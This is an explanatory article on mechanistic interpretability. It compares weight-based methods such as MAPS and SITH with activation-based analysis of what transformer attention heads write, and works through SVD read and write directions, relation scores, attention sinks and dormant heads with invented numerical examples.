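# What an attention head could write and what it writes: weight analysis compared with activation analysis

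## What an attention head reads, where it looks and what it writes

An attention head is a small, repeated unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. At each position in a text, a head gathers information from earlier positions and adds the result to what the network already holds there. Even a mid-sized model has about a thousand heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, can study what a head does through its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training, or through its activations, which are the numbers computed when the model runs on a particular text.

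A head's weights and its activations can suggest different answers about what it does. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, found heads whose weights link countries to capitals. When the vector for a country is passed through these weights, its capital is among the top-scoring words. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, recorded heads in running models and found many that, on some kinds of text, put most of their attention on the first token and add almost nothing. One head could fit both descriptions. Its weights could link Egypt to Cairo, while over many pages of ordinary prose it attends to the first token and barely changes the model's state. To decide what such a head's function is, we first need to know what it computes.

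### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models operate on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Their basic training task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. Elhelo and Geva put its size at about 50,000 tokens for the open models GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2, and about 130,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1. Many models also place the same special token, called the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, at the start of every text.

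The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Every component reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. A component's addition therefore stays until another component adds its negative. The width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

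Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads carry information from one position to another. Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads (1,024 in total), and Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads (5,120 in total).

In standard descriptions of the transformer, a layer concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block and summing the results gives exactly the same output, so it makes sense to ask what a single head adds. It is less certain that the head is also the natural unit of what the model has learned. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a small four-layer language model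 into simple parts and found that the parts in its attention layers typically span several heads.

A model that predicts the next token must not have access to it in advance, so a causal mask blocks each position from attending to later ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and it is the only token that every position can attend to. In a text that starts with BOS, this token is BOS.

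### The two formulas

Stack the residual-stream vectors of an n-token text as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns. In the notation of Elhelo and Geva, which omits bias terms, one head computes:

```
A = softmax( X W_QK X^T / sqrt(d_head) )
Y = A X W_VO
```

The first formula computes where the head looks. The product X W_QK X^T is a table of scores with one entry for each pair of positions, and the query-key matrix W_QK determines which pairs of vectors score highly. Dividing by the square root of d_head, the head's internal width (often 64 or 128), keeps the scores in a moderate range. The causal mask then removes all entries for later positions. Softmax exponentiates the remaining scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total. The resulting table A holds the attention weights, which are between 0 and 1.

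The second formula settles what the head adds. A X gives, for each position, a weighted average of the vectors that the position attends to. The value-output matrix W_VO (some papers call it the OV matrix) turns that average into the head's output. Written for a single position i, the output is

```
y_i = sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij x_j W_VO
```

and the model adds y_i to the residual stream at position i. In practice X is a normalised copy of the residual stream, because current models rescale the vectors before each block.

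Softmax makes every row of A sum to 1, so a head can spread its attention or concentrate it, but it cannot attend to nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the head's output as a convex combination of value vectors, which are what the head extracts from each attended token. A convex combination is an average with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The output can therefore be tiny only if the heavily weighted value vectors are tiny or cancel one another.

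Elhage and colleagues had already found tiny values in their toy models. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, attend to the first token when there is no earlier occurrence, "and do nothing". In a made-up example, 95% of the attention falls on the first token, BOS, whose vector has length 0.1 after W_VO, and the other 5% falls on tokens whose transformed vectors have length at most 2. The output then has length at most 0.195, about a tenth of the 2 that the head could reach by attending only to one of the other tokens. A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink.

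W_QK and W_VO do not change after training. X changes with each text, and so does A, which the model computes from X. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention pattern as a router that controls how information flows between tokens, while W_VO determines which information moves. Elhage and colleagues make this division precise with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. With A held constant, the head's output is a linear function of X, and W_VO alone determines which function. This is why it makes sense to study W_VO by itself. On a real text, however, X determines the routing as well as supplying the content, so a W_VO that would turn Egypt into Cairo has no such effect while the head attends to BOS.

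### Read and write directions

A value-output matrix is a d-by-d table, which for d = 4,096 means nearly 17 million numbers, and inspecting them one by one tells a reader nothing. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to rewrite any matrix as a sum of much simpler ones:

```
W_VO = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ... + σ_r u_r v_r^T
```

Each term pairs a read direction u with a write direction v and gives the pair a strength σ, its singular value. All the directions have length 1, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The number of pairs r cannot exceed d_head, because everything the head moves passes through a space with d_head dimensions. In the vision model that Gentile and colleagues study, r is 64, so 64 pairs describe a head's W_VO completely.

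Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show what the sum does to an input vector x:

```
x W_VO = sum over k of  σ_k (x · u_k) v_k^T
```

The dot product x · u_k measures how much x points along the read direction u_k. The head multiplies this amount by σ_k and writes that much of v_k. If σ_k is 3 and x · u_k is 0.5, the head contributes 1.5 units of v_k, before attention scales it down. If the dot product is negative, the head contributes a negative multiple of v_k. If x is perpendicular to u_k, the contribution is zero, however large σ_k is.

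So a singular value is a gain, which measures how much the head scales a signal but not how often that signal arrives. Gentile and colleagues note in a footnote that the effective contribution of a write direction also depends on how well the inputs align with its read direction, and on the attention scores. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about network weights in general. If weights read from directions that are absent from the activations on some input, they project those activations to zero and have no further effect on that input.

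The pairs may also be the wrong way to divide the matrix. SVD forces the directions to be perpendicular and produces only r of them, but the concepts a model has learned may not fit either constraint. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues allows more pieces than the rank of the matrix and groups weights by their downstream effects, but it requires running the model on data.

### From vectors to words, and the test by removal

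A write direction is a list of d numbers, which the unembedding matrix U can translate into scores for tokens. U has d rows and one column for every token in the vocabulary. At the end of a run, the model multiplies the last residual-stream vector by U to get one score (a logit) per token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the last vector is the sum of everything the components have added, so each score is also a sum, with one share for each head and each MLP, as Ferrando and colleagues set out. An analyst can therefore multiply a single head's output, or a single write direction, by U and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. The list covers only the direct route to the output. Later layers also read what the head has written and may turn it into something else.

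CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Its vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats them as tokens, and puts a learned class token in front that collects information from all of them. A learned projection then maps the final class-token vector into the shared space. Because the vision transformer has no vocabulary to score, Gentile and colleagues use short text descriptions as the dictionary and compare their vectors with the heads' write directions in the shared space.

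Word lists of this kind show association. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on a head, researchers ablate the head, meaning they remove its output and watch what changes. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean-ablation with an average over many inputs. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ablation from activation patching, which substitutes the activation from another input or a perturbed version.

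Elhelo and Geva zero-ablated the heads that MAPS, their weight-based method, had marked as country-to-capital heads. The model's accuracy on prompts that ask for a capital fell from 0.97 to 0.00, whereas removing randomly chosen heads left it at 0.95. Removing the capital heads barely changed accuracy on control tasks (0.89 before, 0.90 after). This is strong evidence that the model relies on the marked heads, as a group, to answer prompts about capitals. It doesn't show how much those heads contribute when the text is about something else.

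Ablation has weaknesses of its own, which Ferrando and colleagues review. Setting an output to zero can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and the damage may reflect how unusual those states are. Later components can also compensate for the loss, making a head that normally matters look dispensable.

### Static and live, dormant and inactive

Static analysis infers what a head does from its weights, without running the model. Live analysis infers it from attention weights, value vectors and outputs recorded on real inputs. Gentile and colleagues call these approaches weight-based and activation-based interpretability. Static analysis covers every operation the matrices allow, including those that no test text triggers. Because it uses no data, it can't show how often the head performs each operation. Live analysis measures what the head did, but only on the texts chosen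 for the test.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines a weight component by a read direction, a write direction and a function that identifies the tokens where the component matters. The component "fires" only where that function is above zero. The two directions come from the weights, but the function depends on the input activations.

Guo and colleagues call a head active for a given token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream, and dormant if its contribution is minimal. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call a head inactive on an input if its output can be set to zero with little or no loss of performance. Dormant heads are usually inactive too, since removing a very small output tends to change very little. But a head can be inactive without being dormant if it writes a large vector that other heads duplicate.

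The same idea applies inside a head. Suppose static analysis assigns the concept "capital cities" to one of a head's write directions. The write coefficient is how much of that direction the head adds at a given position on a given input. If the coefficient stays near zero across a stated set of inputs, "capital cities" is a dormant concept of that head for that set, even if the head's other write directions are active.

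The definition needs the words "for that set" because a coefficient depends on A and X, which both change with the text. Even if a head writes little on a thousand documents, it could write a lot on the next one. Guo and colleagues report that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Someone who had recorded it only on encyclopedia articles could have concluded that it does almost nothing, which would be true for those articles but not for the code.

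## Listing what a head could write from its weights

Since W_VO stays fixed after training, an analyst can multiply any vector by it and look at the result without text or a forward pass. The analyst has to choose which vectors to try and how to describe the results. Elhelo and Geva try the vectors of the model's own vocabulary and look at which words each one turns into, once with a list of relations fixed in advance and once without a list. Gentile and colleagues split W_VO into its read and write directions and label each direction, instead of testing particular inputs.

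### A score for every pair of tokens

A model's embedding matrix E has one row per vocabulary token, holding the vector that enters the residual stream when that token appears. MAPS multiplies E, the head's value-output matrix and the unembedding matrix U together:

```
M = E W_VO U
```

The result has a row and a column for every token, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 each head gets a table of 2.5 billion scores. The entry in the row for France and the column for Paris is

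```
M[France, Paris] = e_France W_VO U_Paris
```

where e_France is the embedding of France and U_Paris is the column of U that scores Paris. Leaving normalisation aside, this is how much the head would raise the score of Paris if it put all its attention on France and read France's embedding directly. A whole row lists what the head would turn one token into. A head that copies tokens has its high scores on the diagonal, where each token meets itself.

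Elhelo and Geva pass the embeddings through the normalisation and MLP of the model's first layer before using them as a head's input. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP, and for Llama 3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. The method therefore includes a small part of the model's computation, applied to each token separately, and they chose whether to include it based on results.

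### Checking a head against a known relation

M has far too many subsets of rows to inspect them all. A relation such as "country to capital" narrows the search to a few dozen entries of M. Elhelo and Geva collected word pairs for 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (a word and its first letter), knowledge (a country and its capital), linguistic (an adjective and its comparative) and translation (an English word and its French or Spanish equivalent). The pairs come from Wikidata, word lists, earlier datasets and ChatGPT, with manual or automatic checks on some of them. Both words must be single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which leaves 32 country–capital pairs for the Pythia models, 43 for GPT-2 and Phi-2, and 45 for Llama 3.1.

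The relation score is the share of pairs for which the head ranks the target highly:

```
phi_R(M) = (pairs (s, t) in R with t among the top k scores in row s)
           / (all pairs in R)
```

Suppose, with invented ranks, that Paris ranks 3rd by score in the row for France, Cairo 1st in the row for Egypt, Santiago 14th in the row for Chile and Sofia 400th in the row for Bulgaria. With k = 10, only France and Egypt count, so phi is 2/4, or 0.5. With k = 25, Chile also counts and phi rises to 0.75.

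The value of k is 10 for GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia, and 25 for Llama 3.1. Elhelo and Geva keep k low so that a hit means the head strongly favours the target. They use a larger k for Llama because its larger vocabulary has more ways of writing the same thing. Its tokenizer has 13 tokens for "water", counting capitalised forms, forms with punctuation attached and the words for water in other languages, while Pythia's has five. Near-duplicates like these could fill a top-ten list and push the right answer just below it. The test is stricter for copying tokens and copying names, where k is 1 (3 for Llama).

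In MAPS, a head "implements" a relation if phi reaches 15%. This is a low threshold, since five capitals out of 32 are enough for Pythia. To test whether the embeddings of France and Paris are so similar that almost any matrix would link them, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices in place of the W_VO matrices, with entries that had the same mean and spread as the real ones in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

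This control rules out embedding similarity as the main explanation, but it doesn't justify giving a head with five capitals the same name as a head with 31. The best heads score far above the threshold. The highest country-to-capital score is 0.98 in GPT-2 xl and 0.97 in both Pythia models, though only 0.49 in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for a relation spread over a wide range instead of forming high and low groups, so any cut-off will sort heads into two kinds when they differ only in degree.

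Phi also depends only on ranks. Multiplying a head's W_VO by a thousand would keep the entries in each row of M in the same order, so every relation score would stay the same. Two heads with a score of 0.9 could therefore differ enormously in how much they add to the residual stream, even before accounting for attention.

Some heads lower a target's score. To detect these, Elhelo and Geva flip the sign of the row and apply the same test, so the most strongly suppressed tokens rank first. If Paris had the lowest score in France's row, it would be first in the flipped row, and the pair would count towards "suppresses the capital of a country". Depending on the model, 20% to 36% of the classified heads implement at least one suppression relation.

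### What the relation scores found in six models

The table covers seven of the 20 relations and gives the number of heads that reached the threshold for each. The first number in each cell counts heads that promote the target and the second counts heads that suppress it.

| Model | Name copying | Country to capital | Adjective to comparative | Verb to past tense | Word to first letter | Word to synonym | Word to homophone |
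|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 / 23 | 60 / 19 | 45 / 11 | 15 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Phi-2 | 25 / 9 | 17 / 8 | 47 / 29 | 27 / 21 | 5 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 / 9 | 26 / 5 | 27 / 15 | 17 / 8 | 13 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 / 7 | 31 / 5 | 28 / 19 | 28 / 7 | 13 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 15 / 9 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
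| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 / 8 | 26 / 10 | 25 / 13 | 18 / 10 | 19 / 11 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |

Many heads can share a relation. In GPT-2 xl, 60 of the 1,200 heads promote capitals, so the model has no single capital head. Elhelo and Geva point out that this matters for research that tries to locate or edit a fact in a model. By contrast, almost no heads in any model promote homophones (such as "steal" and "steel"). The classified heads lie mostly in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may do work that can't be expressed in terms of output words.

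Scanning every head also finds heads that a task-based search would have no reason to examine. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small works out which person a sentence refers to, and found three heads that copy names and two that suppress them. MAPS gives all five the matching label. It also labels 21 other heads in that model as name copiers. Wang and colleagues had already listed six of these as backups, which take over when the main heads are removed. MAPS missed one backup of each type.

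Many heads implement relations from more than one category. For example, a head might map countries to capitals and also adjectives to comparatives. These multi-category heads make up 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Elhelo and Geva describe this as a general decline with model size, which could mean that larger models have room for more specialized heads. They treat Llama 3.1 8B, also at 11%, as an exception and suggest that the cause may be its grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value weights.

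Size looks like a weak explanation for the decline, though. Pythia 12B has the same share as Pythia 6.9B, and Llama 3.1 70B has the same share as a model in the same family with about a ninth as many parameters. All of the decline is between families, which differ in much more than size. Llama has a larger vocabulary and was analyzed with a different k, and both Llama models use grouped-query attention. The list of relations also differs, because only Llama had enough translation pairs to include them. The longer list should make it easier for a Llama head to fall into several categories, so it can't explain Llama's low figure, but the other differences might.

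The count covers only the 20 relations on the list, so any head, labeled or not, may have a clear function that the list omits.

### Describing a head without a list of relations

To get around the fixed list, Elhelo and Geva let each head's weights pick the words to look at. The obvious approach is to take the highest scores anywhere in M, but those scores depend partly on how long the token embeddings are, and they can all come from one or two rows. So they first rank the tokens by a saliency ratio:

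```
saliency of t = ||e_t W_VO|| / ||e_t||
```

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the ratio measures how much W_VO stretches or shrinks a token's embedding. Suppose one token's embedding has length 10 and comes out with length 4, while another's has length 2 and comes out with length 1.8. The first produces the longer output, but its ratio is 0.4 and the second's is 0.9, so the second ranks higher. In terms of the singular value decomposition, the tokens with high ratios are those whose embeddings point along the read directions with the largest gains. In GPT-2 xl, the word pairs found this way barely overlap with those found by taking the top scores in M (the average overlap, shared items divided by all items, is 0.01).

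For each head, the pipeline takes the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and lists the five tokens that each one maps to most strongly in M. It then gives the 30 lines to OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructs it to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear".

In the lists, head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Head 13 in layer 22 maps medical words to the relevant part of the body, such as "retinal" to "eye" and "psori", the beginning of "psoriasis", to "skin". In GPT-2 xl, head 2 in layer 26 seems to specialize in science fiction and fantasy, mapping "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

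Elhelo and Geva ran the pipeline on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. Of the 107 heads with a pattern that they examined more closely, 38% had semantic patterns, 36% algorithmic ones (such as capitalising a word) and 26% linguistic ones (such as completing a word fragment).

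The 62% is probably too high. Five graduate students read the lists for 272 of the heads and judged whether each had a pattern, counting one only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lines. GPT-4o agreed with them on 80% of the heads. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of the sampled heads, it described a pattern that the students did not see. It also described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the students saw one. If the sample is typical, the share of heads with a recognisable pattern is closer to half than to 62%. GPT-4o's errors were more common in the lower layers, where the students found fewer and stranger patterns.

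A description covers only the 30 tokens, out of some 50,000, that the head acts on most strongly. "Medical terms to body parts" could accurately describe what the head does with those 30 tokens even if it does something quite different with the rest of the vocabulary. The pipeline also uses only the tokens that a head promotes, so it would miss a head that mainly suppresses tokens.

Elhelo and Geva did examine the whole vocabulary in a simpler way, by measuring how unevenly a head's saliency ratios are distributed and how many different tokens are the top target of some row. In the early layers, a head's strongest effects fall on a narrower set of inputs. The number of different top targets generally shrinks in deeper layers, apart from a slight rise at the end. They tentatively suggest that later heads map a wide range of tokens to a small range of outputs. If so, a late head's list of outputs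 could look tidy partly because the head has few outputs.

### From token pairs to write directions

A relation cuts across the internal structure of W_VO. Substituting the singular value decomposition into the definition of M gives

```
M = sum over k of  σ_k (E u_k) (v_k^T U)
```

Here E u_k is a column that gives every token's match with the k-th read direction, and v_k^T U is a row that gives every token's score under the paired write direction. The entry for France and Paris is a sum over all the pairs. Suppose one pair has gain 3, a match of 0.5 with France and a score of 2 for Paris, so it contributes 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. Another has gain 1, a match of −0.4 and a score of 1.5, so it contributes 1 × −0.4 × 1.5 = −0.6. If the head had only these two pairs, the entry would be 2.4. A head with 64 or 128 pairs can reach a high score for Paris through many small contributions, so it could pass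 the country-to-capital test without any write direction that looks like a list of capitals.

Labelling each write direction gives a different inventory of the same matrix. Beren Millidge and Sid Black did this for language models in a 2022 post. As Elhelo and Geva describe it, they projected the singular vectors of attention and MLP weights onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting words. Each direction gets a short list of tokens and a name for what they have in common. Elhelo and Geva object that such a list leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, it can show that a head can write words about the sea, but not which words would make it do so.

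Gentile and colleagues object instead that a list of nearest neighbours may capture only part of a direction's meaning. If a write direction stands for "a red apple" and the dictionary contains only "red" and "apple", a search for the closest entry will return one of them and lose the combination. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), keeps the decomposition but replaces the nearest-neighbour search. They apply it to an open version of CLIP whose vision transformer has 24 layers of 16 heads. They study the last four layers, which have 64 pairs per head and so 4,096 write directions to label.

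Before labelling a write direction, Gentile and colleagues map it from the residual stream into the space that CLIP's images and captions share. They do this by passing it through the model's final normalisation and projection, as if it were the finished representation of an image. They then subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from every candidate label, because image and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space. They call SITH data-free, and it needs no recordings of individual heads, but the average image vector, which is the same for every head, comes from a dataset of real images, Conceptual 12M.

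The candidate labels are the entries of ConceptNet 5.5, a database of about 1.35 million words and short phrases in many languages. A label can only contain what is in the dictionary, so the choice of dictionary matters. Gentile and colleagues compared ConceptNet with three smaller dictionaries, of 3,498, 15,000 and 153,000 entries, and found that it allowed closer approximations with every labelling method they tried.

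### How COMP builds a label

The labelling algorithm is called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit). It approximates a direction as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, using only positive weights, and it picks the concepts one at a time:

1. Start with the whole direction as the part still to explain, called the residual r.
2. Give every concept in the dictionary a score and add the best one to the label.
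3. Recompute the weights of all the concepts chosen so far, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the original direction.
4. Subtract that sum from the original direction to get the new residual, and return to step 2 until the label has K concepts.

An older algorithm, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP), follows the same steps and scores a concept only by how well it matches the residual. That gives good approximations, but the concepts often have little to do with one another, because each new one has the job of mopping up whatever the others left behind. COMP adds a second term to the score:

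```
score(c) = r · c + λ × (average similarity of c to the concepts already chosen)
```

The number λ sets how much coherence counts. At λ = 0, COMP is the same as NNOMP. Most of the published labels use λ = 0.3 and K = 5.

Suppose the algorithm has already picked "apple" and two candidates remain. "Fire engine" matches the residual at 0.40 and has a similarity of 0.10 to "apple", while "red fruit" matches the residual at 0.30 and has a similarity of 0.60 to "apple". NNOMP would choose "fire engine" because it matches the residual better. With λ = 0.3, COMP scores "fire engine" at 0.43 and "red fruit" at 0.48, so it chooses "red fruit". This makes the label easier to understand, but the chosen candidate matches the residual less well at this step.

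Because of this trade-off, the coherence of a COMP label comes partly from the algorithm. If a direction combined apples and fire engines, the coherence term would make the label less likely to show both.

### What the labels look like, and how closely they fit

In head 8 of layer 23, the write direction with the largest gain is labelled "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The next four write purple, blue, orange and a mixture of yellow and blue. The read directions are also colours, and the top pair reads something yellowish and writes red. Head 11 of the same layer has directions for letters of the alphabet, and head 0 has directions for materials such as leather, steel and paper. A direction in layer 20 is labelled "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A reader can easily infer the idea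 of a pair from this list, although no single entry states it.

Some directions are less coherent. One of the five leading write directions in the materials head is described by the phrases "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", which Gentile and colleagues summarise as steel plus drink. These examples also come from heads selected for display, and from the five pairs with the largest gains in each head. The other 59 pairs in a head may be harder to name. Still, Gentile and colleagues found the same themes in other models. Colour heads appear in a smaller and a larger version of CLIP, and location heads appear in the larger version and in MobileCLIP, which has a different architecture and training procedure.

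They evaluated the labels for fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the label, which measures how closely the two point the same way. Interpretability is a rating from 1 to 5, by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, of how coherent the concepts in a label are as a group. They compared COMP with NNOMP and with taking the concepts most similar to the direction, for labels of 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts.

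Taking the most similar concepts gave very coherent labels with poor fidelity, which hardly improved as the labels got longer, presumably because further synonyms for a word like "red" add nothing to the first few. NNOMP had high fidelity but low coherence, even with only five concepts. COMP struck the best balance. The same ordering held in all four layers, and for the read directions that Gentile and colleagues tested in the last layer. Both measures improved towards the last layer, possibly because earlier layers handle simpler visual features, which a dictionary of words describes poorly, and because the final projection is less appropriate for directions written well before the last layer.

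COMP optimises for coherence, so its higher coherence rating than NNOMP's is unsurprising. Its small loss of fidelity is more informative.

None of the methods reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues think the remainder is partly noise with no nameable content. In support, they replaced the write directions of the whole last layer with their reconstructions and found that the model's image classification accuracy hardly changed on four datasets. This is decent evidence that the labels keep the information needed to name objects in pictures. It's weaker evidence that the remainder is noise in general, because information that doesn't help tell flowers or cars apart could be useful for something else.

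The decomposition causes two further problems. The first is that the signs are arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both u and v in a pair leaves W_VO unchanged, so either end of a direction could be the positive one. COMP uses only positive weights, so it describes only one end. When an input points away from the "yellowish" read direction, the head writes the opposite of its "red" direction, which the label doesn't describe.

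The other problem arises when two pairs have equal gains, because the decomposition can then rotate them together in any way and still be valid. When the gains are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can thoroughly mix the two directions. The separate labels for these directions may therefore not describe a property of the head, although the plane they span still does.

### What the lists leave out

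The main omission in MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva acknowledge, is W_QK. M doesn't depend on where the head attends, so the score for France and Paris would be the same in a head that always attends to country names and in one that never does. Their formula also drops the bias terms, constant vectors that some models add when computing a head's values and output. Because the method expresses every operation as a pair of tokens, it can't represent idioms or anything to do with a word's position in the text. Elhelo and Geva did test the scores against live outputs and by removing heads, and the labels did too well on the tasks they were built around to be dismissed as artefacts.

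SITH also sets aside W_QK, which Gentile and colleagues leave for future work. They caution that a direction's effect also depends on how well the input matches the read direction and on the attention scores, and this caveat applies to every label in the catalogue. For example, the pair that reads yellowish and writes red may write almost no red on a picture where the head attends to nothing yellow.

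## From a possible write to an actual one

How much red a head writes on a particular picture is a single number, and the formulas given so far are enough to compute it. Take the head's output at position i, which is the sum of A_ij x_j W_VO over the positions j. Replace W_VO with its sum of read and write pairs, and collect everything that multiplies the write direction v_k:

```
y_i = sum over k of  c_k(i) v_k^T

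c_k(i) = σ_k × [ sum over j ≤ i of  A_ij (x_j · u_k) ]
```

The number c_k(i) is the write coefficient. For each position, it takes the match between the vector there and the read direction, and multiplies it by the attention that position receives. It then adds up the results and scales the total by the gain σ_k. (CLIP's vision transformer has no causal mask, so there the sum runs over all the patches.)

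Static analysis supplies σ_k, u_k and v_k, but not A or x.

Because the write directions are perpendicular and have length 1, an analyst who has recorded the head's output can also take its dot product with v_k to get c_k(i) directly, bias terms aside. The squares of the coefficients add up to the squared length of the output, so each square gives one direction's share of what the head wrote. The dot product gives the size of a write, but to find out why a coefficient is small, the analyst needs the attention weights and the matches separately.

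### Attention multiplied by size

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of measuring attention weights together with the vectors they multiply. Many researchers at the time judged what a head was doing from its attention weights alone. The paper instead measured the length of α f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output weights transform it.

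They tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but by the length measure, the token contributed little. The heads that attended to it most tended to have the shortest transformed vectors for it (rank correlation −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words).

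Length doesn't record direction, so ten units of "red" and ten units of "blue" have the same length. The write coefficient keeps the product and splits it by direction. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) does something similar with one chosen direction, the unembedding column of the correct answer. In the paper's illustration, two heads read "Eiffel Tower" in a passage from which the model has to work out the name "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but barely changes the score of "Yuki". The other gives it a weight of 0.08 and raises the score of "Yuki" by 1.3.

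To see whether the extra factor helps, they ranked heads by this score and by attention alone, disrupted the top heads in each ranking, and measured how well the model still answered such questions. In Qwen3-8B, disrupting the top 50 heads by write score lowered answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000, while disrupting the top 50 by attention lowered it to 0.148. The write score was clearly better in three of the six models, about equal in two, and worse in Gemma-3-27B.

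### One matrix, three outputs

In this invented example, a head has two read and write pairs, with gains of 4 and 1, and can attend to BOS and three other tokens.

| | BOS | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with u_1, cases A and B | 0.02 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Match with u_1, case C | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match with u_2, all cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention, case A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
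| Attention, cases B and C | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

In case A, BOS acts as an attention sink, and the coefficients are

```
c_1 = 4 × (0.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 3) = 0.198
c_2 = 1 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)     = 0.03
```

The same arithmetic for the other cases gives:

| Case | c_1 | c_2 | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the head attends to the sink | 0.198 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| B: the head attends to a matching token | 10.8 | 0.93 | 10.8 |
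| C: as B, but only BOS matches u_1, and barely | 0.006 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

W_VO is the same in all three cases, so any label based on it is also the same. But the head writes about 55 times as much of v_1 in case B as in case A. In case C, it writes over 150 times as much of v_2 as of v_1, even though v_2 has only a quarter of v_1's gain. Judging the head's speciality by its gains would therefore give the wrong direction in case C.

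Even in case A, token 2 contributes more than BOS to what the head writes along v_1. Token 2 contributes 0.12 units with 1% of the attention, while BOS contributes 0.078 units with 97%. An analyst who looked only at the attention pattern would have attributed nearly all of this write to BOS.

The coefficient c_2, by contrast, is the share of attention that doesn't go to BOS, because all three ordinary tokens match u_2 equally well. It would stay the same if the head moved its attention from token 2 to token 4. A direction like this can be very active and still carry no information about which word the head attended to.

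### Dormant from routing, dormant from content

The concept attached to v_1 is dormant in cases A and C. Case A is dormancy from routing, where token 2 matches the read direction well but the head attends elsewhere. This is common in trained heads because softmax forces them to put their attention somewhere. Case C is dormancy from content, where the head attends to the same place as in case B but nothing there matches the read direction.

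A simple bound helps to tell the two apart. The attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so no attention pattern can push a coefficient beyond the gain times the best match available:

```
|c_k(i)| ≤ σ_k × (largest |x_j · u_k| over j ≤ i)
```

For v_1 the ceiling is 12 in cases A and B and 0.08 in case C. If the ceiling is high and the coefficient is low, the cause is routing, because a different attention pattern would have produced the write. If the ceiling is low, the cause is content, because no attention pattern could have produced the write on that input. Both causes can apply at once, since a head may attend to the sink in a text that has nothing for it to read.

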